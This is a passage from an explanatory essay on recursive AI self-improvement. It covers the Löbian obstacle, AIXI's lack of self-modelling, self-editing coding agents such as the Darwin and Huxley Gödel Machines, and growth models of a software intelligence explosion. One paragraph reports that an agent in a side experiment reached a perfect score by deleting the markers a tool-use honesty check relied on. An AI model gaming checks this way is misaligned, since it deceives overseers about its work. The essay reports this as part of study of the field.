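3. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$".
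4. By assumption, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Combined with step 3, this gives "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$ is true", which is $\psi$.
5. $T$ has now proved $\psi$, so by step 2 it also proves $\varphi$.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" only for claims it can already prove. An agent that could prove this for every claim could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*. A Gödel machine meets it when it tries to change its proof searcher, because it has to show that whatever the new searcher proves useful will in fact be useful.

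The agent could instead build a successor with slightly weaker axioms. If it starts with 100 levels of axioms, each strong enough to justify trusting the one below, it can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98. After 100 rewrites, no levels are left. Each version can prove less than the last, though it may be faster.

An agent that trusts its successors too easily runs into a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it leaves the job to that version. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

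Some replies restrict the agent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean being unable to change some of its code, so that it keeps a fixed core, as Hutter's algorithm does. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It argues that most standard models of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this.

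Other replies give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong hadn't shown that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next, and Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a reasoner could plausibly trust its own estimates if it remained willing to revise them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

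These replies suggest that the obstacle limits an agent's certainty rather than its ability to improve itself. An agent willing to accept a small risk can rewrite itself, but the risks add up. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that they survive 1,000 rewrites is about 37%. At 99.99% per rewrite, it is about 90%. This risk wouldn't slow down an agent that didn't care about preserving its goals, but it matters a lot for whether a self-improving machine ends up doing what its designers wanted, which was Yudkowsky's reason for studying the problem.

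### An agent outside its own world

AIXI can't consider rewriting itself because it can't represent itself. It models every environment as a computable program, but AIXI is incomputable, so none of these programs can contain an exact copy of it. The AIXI equation also separates the agent from its environment, so nothing in the environment computes the agent's choices.

When AIXI plans ahead, it assumes that it will make every later choice by the same perfect calculation. Suppose a robot that follows AIXI's equation could spend a day installing a second processor. The equation includes the reward the robot loses that day but no gain from better choices later, because those choices are already perfect in the calculation. If the robot could earn a point by pulling out one of its own memory chips, the equation would include the point but not the damage to the robot's thinking.

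AIXI can learn about some kinds of damage. One of its candidate programs may describe a world in which the robot's arm stops responding once the chip is gone, and the equation would count the lost reward. But the robot might get evidence for that program only by pulling out the chip. Even then, it would model the damage as a change in how the world responds to its choices, not in how it makes them.

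Limiting the computation doesn't solve the problem. AIXI*tl* runs so many programs for each decision that none of them could fully simulate it within the time limit each program gets. This is a difficulty for Hutter, who expects agents that fall short of AIXI to improve themselves. To recognize the benefit of a faster processor, an agent has to treat its own computation as something its actions can change. Hutter's equation leaves this out.

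The Gödel machine doesn't have this gap, since its axioms describe its own code and hardware. Schmidhuber sees no circularity here, because a program can contain a complete description of itself, just as some programs print their own code. He gives the example of a machine with a 100-year lifetime that proves it should spend ten years building faster hardware.

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents inside their environment. The environment runs the agent, can modify it and limits its time and memory, so by this measure a faster processor can be worth having. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, extended the theory of AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent is uncertain about itself in the same way as about the rest of the world. The work is mainly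 about groups of agents that have to predict one another, and it still assumes far more computation than any real machine has. It partly brings AIXI into the world it models but doesn't show how much an agent would gain from upgrading itself.

### Programs that edit their own code

Working systems that rewrite themselves replace proofs with tests. The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, improves a coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and a program around it that gives the model instructions and tools for reading, editing and running code. The system keeps an archive of versions of this agent and repeats the following steps:

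1. Choose a version from the archive, favouring those that have scored well or have few descendants.
2. Have that version look at the record of a task it failed and edit its own code.
3. Test the new version on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it still works.

The agent could change its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing from the archive stayed the same. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real faults from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

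Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the system in which the original agent made all the edits. This version did worse than the full system, which is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that improving the improver helps. The edits were fairly ordinary. For example, the agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to write several solutions and pick the best.

Unlike proof, testing can also give a high score to an agent that hasn't improved. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop an agent from claiming to have used tools it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on.

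A high score also doesn't mean that an agent is good at improving itself. Suppose version A solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants solve 39% to 41%, while version B solves 35% but its descendants reach 45%. A search that chooses versions by score will keep working on A. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) instead judge each version by an estimate of how well its descendants will do. They show that, under certain assumptions, having the true values instead of estimates would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine.

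*Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a system that did better than earlier self-editing agents on both SWE-bench Verified (a checked subset of SWE-bench) and Polyglot, and took less processor time. The researchers also developed an agent using a small language model, GPT-5 mini, then ran it with the larger GPT-5 on a different set of tasks. It matched the best officially checked results of agents designed by people. The paper calls this "human-level", which refers to those human-designed coding agents, not to human programmers. The result suggests that the edits weren't just tricks for getting more out of one model.

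This method suits programming particularly well because the agent uses the same skill to solve the tasks and to rewrite itself. An agent that got better at diagnosing diseases might be no better at editing its own code. A more recent design, hyperagents, is meant to extend self-improvement to other fields by making the procedure for proposing changes editable as well.

*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, a survey from 2026, also counts models that criticise their own answers or train on their own output as self-improvement. It includes systems such as AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI. Many of these loops change only a small part of the system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that loops that rely on testing plateau because the system's model of itself is too coarse to predict its behaviour, but it doesn't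 conclude that recursive self-improvement is impossible.

We can't tell from the Darwin Gödel Machine's results whether such gains would accelerate. A rise from 20% to 50% shows that the original program used its language model poorly, and a better program can only draw out abilities the model already has. For Yudkowsky's multiplication factor $k$ to stay above 1, each round of gains would have to make the next at least as easy to find, which is unlikely to last while the model stays fixed. Most of such an agent's reasoning happens in the language model, and training a better one takes far more compute than editing the program around it.

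## When self-improvement outruns added compute

The self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 couldn't replace the language model that did most of their reasoning. If AI systems did all the research behind better AI, including designing and training new models, could an intelligence explosion happen without more hardware? Hutter doubts that one could happen on fixed compute. A simple growth model from economics shows what the answer depends on.

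### A growth model with fixed hardware

Let $A$ be *software efficiency*, the amount of useful work a fixed set of computers can do, with $A = 1$ for today's software. If $A$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort doubles. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of $A$ takes more work than the last. The *returns to software research*, $r$, are the number of times $A$ doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

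If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes $2^{1/1.2} \approx 1.78$ times as much work as the one before. There are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes $1.78/2 \approx 0.89$ times as long. If $r$ is 0.7, the work grows 2.69-fold each time and every doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At $r = 1$ the added difficulty exactly cancels the added researchers. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, which is one recent estimate of the current pace, the three cases look like this:

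| $r$ | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Endless doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.6 months | 28 months | 41 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 45 months | never complete |
| 0.7 | 5.4 years | 20 years | never complete |

With $r = 1.2$, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the first doubling time, just as they fit into four years in Yudkowsky's series of chip doublings. With $r = 1$, growth is exponential. So $r$ works like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's chain reaction example, where the dividing line is also 1.

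Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the model as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is research effort, $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. If AI does all the research, $E$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

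$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

for some constant $c$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as saying that $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. The table uses $\lambda = 1$.

Progress could still surge dramatically with $r$ below 1, because full automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a person does in a working day. That would make 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people who work at the leading companies now. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's.

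Suppose this jump made software progress only ten times as fast, because the new researchers had to share computers for their experiments. The first doubling would take two weeks. Even with $r = 0.7$, there would be eight doublings in about 13 months, compared with three at today's pace. After that, progress would be slower than it is now. Most people would probably call that year an explosion, even though growth would be slowing throughout. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore treats the initial speed-up separately from $r$.

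### Ceilings, logarithms and delays

The returns can't stay above 1 forever, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because software will eventually reach computational and physical limits. With $r = 1.2$, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's only after about twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement. If the best possible software were only a thousand times as efficient as today's, the ten doublings needed to reach it would take 28 months instead of the 45 they would take at today's pace, and progress would end up about three times as fast as it is now.

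So Hutter could be right about fixed compute even if $r$ is above 1, provided today's software is already fairly close to the best its hardware can run.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) warns against assuming that fast growth will last. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Software improvement could level off too, perhaps in stages. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. An AI would speed up the parts it was good at improving, and progress would stall once the other parts took up most of the computation.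 They call this pattern a growth spurt.

Logarithmic returns are a different kind of limit. Thorstad cites a survey of computer chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in each field had grown only linearly while compute had grown exponentially. He adds that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent since 1972.

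Whether this prevents an explosion depends on where the logarithm applies. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds one point of ability but still doubles the number of automated researchers. With $r = 1$, ability then rises by one point every four and a half months, rather than exponentially. With $r = 1.2$, each point still takes less time than the last. Logarithmic returns of this kind make growth look slower but don't stop the acceleration.

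Suppose research effort grows only with the logarithm of efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency adds the equivalent of one original research team. By the tenth doubling there are ten teams instead of 512. The work has become about 180 times as hard, so this doubling takes 18 times as long as the first, or nearly seven years. Progress fades whatever the value of $r$, as in Yudkowsky's intelligence fizzle.

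Research effort should grow in proportion to efficiency if the gains come from running the same AI on less compute, because halving the compute per researcher allows twice as many researchers. It's much less clear what happens if the gains come from training a better AI. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still grows in proportion, but call this "potentially questionable". The true number could be higher, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

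The model also leaves out delays. A fixed delay in each round of improvement prevents a singularity, as it did in Yudkowsky's series of chip doublings. But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a larger gain than the last. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation took exactly three months and the successive gains were twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold in a year.

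Ord gives another example that needs no fixed delay. If $dA/dt = A \log A$, the growth rate keeps rising as $A$ grows, yet $A$ is finite at every date. The standard model can't produce this kind of growth because it raises $A$ to a fixed power, and any power above 1 makes $A$ infinite at a finite date. The infinity in the table is partly a result of that formula. This matters little in practice, since Ord doubts that anybody in the field expects a real infinity.

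In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson respond to the problem of slow training by noting that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to improve the model. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a three-month run can take nine days and produce a model as good as before, or take three months again and produce a better one. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could also avoid the delay by continuing to improve one trained model instead of starting afresh, though they say it's unclear how far this can go.

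### What is known about r

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that Turing was only slightly better at designing machines, yet he designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. Estimating $r$ from decades of research is a clear improvement on this comparison, but it is also difficult.

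The basic method compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both triple every year, $r$ is 1. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured effort by the number of people publishing in each of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of $r$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values well below 1.

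Averaging across the subfields gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months. But the same formula reaches infinity less than two months later, so this estimate falls close to the point where the model must break down.

The value of $\lambda$ is also strange. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, and Ord takes $\lambda$ to be at most 1 for this reason. The choice matters because the pace depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and $r$ fixes only their ratio:

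| $r$ | $\lambda$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Efficiency gain needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 17 months | about 400-fold |
| 1.39 | 1 | 82% | 23 months | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 1 | 89% | 37 months | 1 million-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 94% | 6 years | 1 trillion-fold |

In the last two rows, the software would probably reach a ceiling long before progress became ten times as fast. So an $r$ slightly above 1 is much weaker evidence for an explosion than the dividing line at 1 suggests.

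Past growth in compute can also inflate estimates of $r$. If researchers and computers contribute equally to progress and both have grown at the same rate, an estimate that credits all the progress to researchers will be double the true value. A measured $r$ of 1.6 would then mean an $r$ of only 0.8 from extra researchers alone. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ would be lower with fixed compute than past data suggest, but they also list reasons why it could be higher, such as improvements made after the main training, which most estimates leave out. The bias from compute seems to matter more for Hutter's claim, because he assumes fixed compute.

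Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model supports the same conclusion, but not independently. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both works draw heavily on the same estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem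 rather than the people working on it.

He is right about that, but the chip figures don't show that a feedback loop would fade. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while effort doubled just over four times, so $r$ was about 5 for chips. That effort includes spending on equipment, so extra people alone would have achieved less. Ideas can get much harder to find while $r$ stays far above 1. The difficulty stops the acceleration only if it grows faster than the workforce.

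Genewein and colleagues answer the objection differently. A developer could increase the number of artificial researchers 18-fold within hours by taking computers off other work, while training that many people would take years. Without redirecting computers, they expect the same increase to take little more than a year at current growth in effective compute. This is good reason to expect a large jump at the start. But the need for more researchers keeps growing, and on fixed hardware the later increases would have to come from better software, so the outcome would again depend on $r$.

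### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Researchers also need computers to try out their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and similar work. If the hardware stayed fixed, millions of automated researchers would have to share it for their experiments, and running the researchers themselves would use some of it.

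In a 2025 paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked whether this would prevent an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues summarise the limited data as showing that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not let a company run more of these experiments. Suppose a useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of a final training run, and a company has enough computing power for 900 experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the final run does twice as much with the same computing power. Each experiment then has to do twice as much too, so the company can still run only 900. If small experiments of a fixed size were enough, it could run 1,800.

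Researchers use scaling laws to predict large training runs from very small ones, which suggests that experiments don't always need to get larger. But a small experiment may reveal little about an idea that works only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive and suggest that AI companies could randomly give teams different amounts of help and compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

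Some algorithms may also need more compute before they help at all. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for training language models had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula for ability $C$, where $T$ is training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

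If $T$ is 100 and $A$ is 50, then $C$ is 5,000. Raising $A$ to 100 doubles $C$ to 10,000, but raising $A$ further has no effect until someone adds compute. If AI were like this, Hutter's doubt would be fully justified.

Another explanation for the pattern is that compute has been growing quickly, so researchers have had good reason to look for algorithms that suit larger computers and little reason to look for ones that work well without them. An AI with fixed hardware would have the opposite incentive. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement could still be possible in that case, if research changed direction. No leading company has tested this, because none has had to work with fixed compute for long.

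Another bottleneck is work that AI can't do, which limits the overall speed-up just as slow components do in *Why AI may not foom*. Thorstad expects this to slow self-improvement, and gives the example of a process that can become at most ten times as fast because a tenth of it doesn't speed up. But that limit would still allow roughly the speed Chan and colleagues describe, a year's worth of progress in five weeks. The two sides mean different things by an explosion. Thorstad argues against sustained acceleration until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and his objections are much stronger against that than against a few years of very rapid progress.

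AI might also keep taking over more of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues report that a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues allows an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. There are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Genewein and colleagues suggest evaluation could be one of them, because a system can't reliably improve itself without tests that improve as fast as it does.

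A real company could also add hardware. Better AI brings in money, which pays for more computers, which make the AI better still. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these loops add up. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loop through money has a strength of 0.5, neither can sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can because their sum is above 1. This is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI rents more servers, than to Hutter's. The loop through money is much slower, though, because chips, power and buildings take time to obtain, and public opposition can interrupt it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

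Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as the singularity hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence, and the evidence on $r$ and on bottlenecks falls far short of that standard. A low probability seems harder to defend for the more modest claim. In a small August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

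### Software against hardware today

To tell whether self-improvement is outrunning added compute, we need to know how fast software improves without added compute. Nobody measures this directly. Researchers usually take the improvement in AI models, subtract what extra compute should have brought, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, which differ a great deal. The last column below shows what each estimate would imply for $r$ if research effort tripled every year, a rough assumption they base on growth in staff and chips.

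| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Implied $r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on text, small models | 1.5-fold | 20 months | 0.4 |
| Training on text, largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Training on text, estimate from 2024 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.0 |
| Whole development process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| Whole development process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.1 |

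Changing only the efficiency estimate can therefore move $r$ from well below 1 to well above it. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, but the same model can give the opposite conclusion with a figure from another row.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, compared with an estimated threefold for software efficiency, so hardware still contributes more. With full automation and $r = 1.2$, software efficiency would double three times in about 20 months. Software would then be improving more than 4.5-fold a year and would have overtaken hardware. With $r = 0.7$, software would overtake hardware only if automation brought a large enough jump at the start, and then only temporarily.

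Full automation is still some way off, but AI does much more of the work than it did a year ago. The main figures come from the companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly the six months to August 2026. Its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

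These numbers measure activity better than progress, since more code doesn't necessarily make a better AI. Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may speed up only modestly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. Chan and colleagues also mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

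People's own estimates of how much AI helps them work vary widely. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, thought that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated about 4 times. But in an influential 2025 trial, Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

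Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to check whether the feedback can already sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Across past models, doubling the training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. They take $r$ to be about 1, so the next doubling needs twice as much research. For progress to keep its pace, those 4.5 points must roughly double research output, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

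The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers is right, each point added about 9%. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

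The inputs to this comparison are uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But if the engineers were only twice as productive, each point added 4%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Their conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself seems more likely than not, though the calculation doesn't rule out that it can.

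They also expect the loop to get stronger. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If productivity rose from 1 to 1.4 over the first eight points and from 1.4 to 4 over the last eight, the overall average would still be 9% per point, but the average for the last eight would be 14%, just below the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the work valuable, but the company didn't publish the share itself, which may still be very small.

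*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold and identifies the main gap in the evidence. Tests measure how well AI does on research tasks, but not yet how much doing better on them speeds up the development of the next system.

One experiment comes closer, and its result favours the sceptics. In July 2026, METR gave AI agents increasing amounts of money to spend on compute while they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results are weak evidence about AI research as a whole, since they came from a single run on one task. But their progress slowed even on the kind of work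 where an AI should do best, because it can test every change by running it.

A stronger loop might also accelerate only part of what people mean by intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that an AI needs to optimise algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop uses only the narrow ones, so it could produce ever faster algorithms, along with better mathematics and software, while progress elsewhere was held back by the need for data from laboratories, factories and hospitals. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one, but it might not stay narrow. An AI looking only for faster algorithms could find one that learned from much less data, which would help in every other field.
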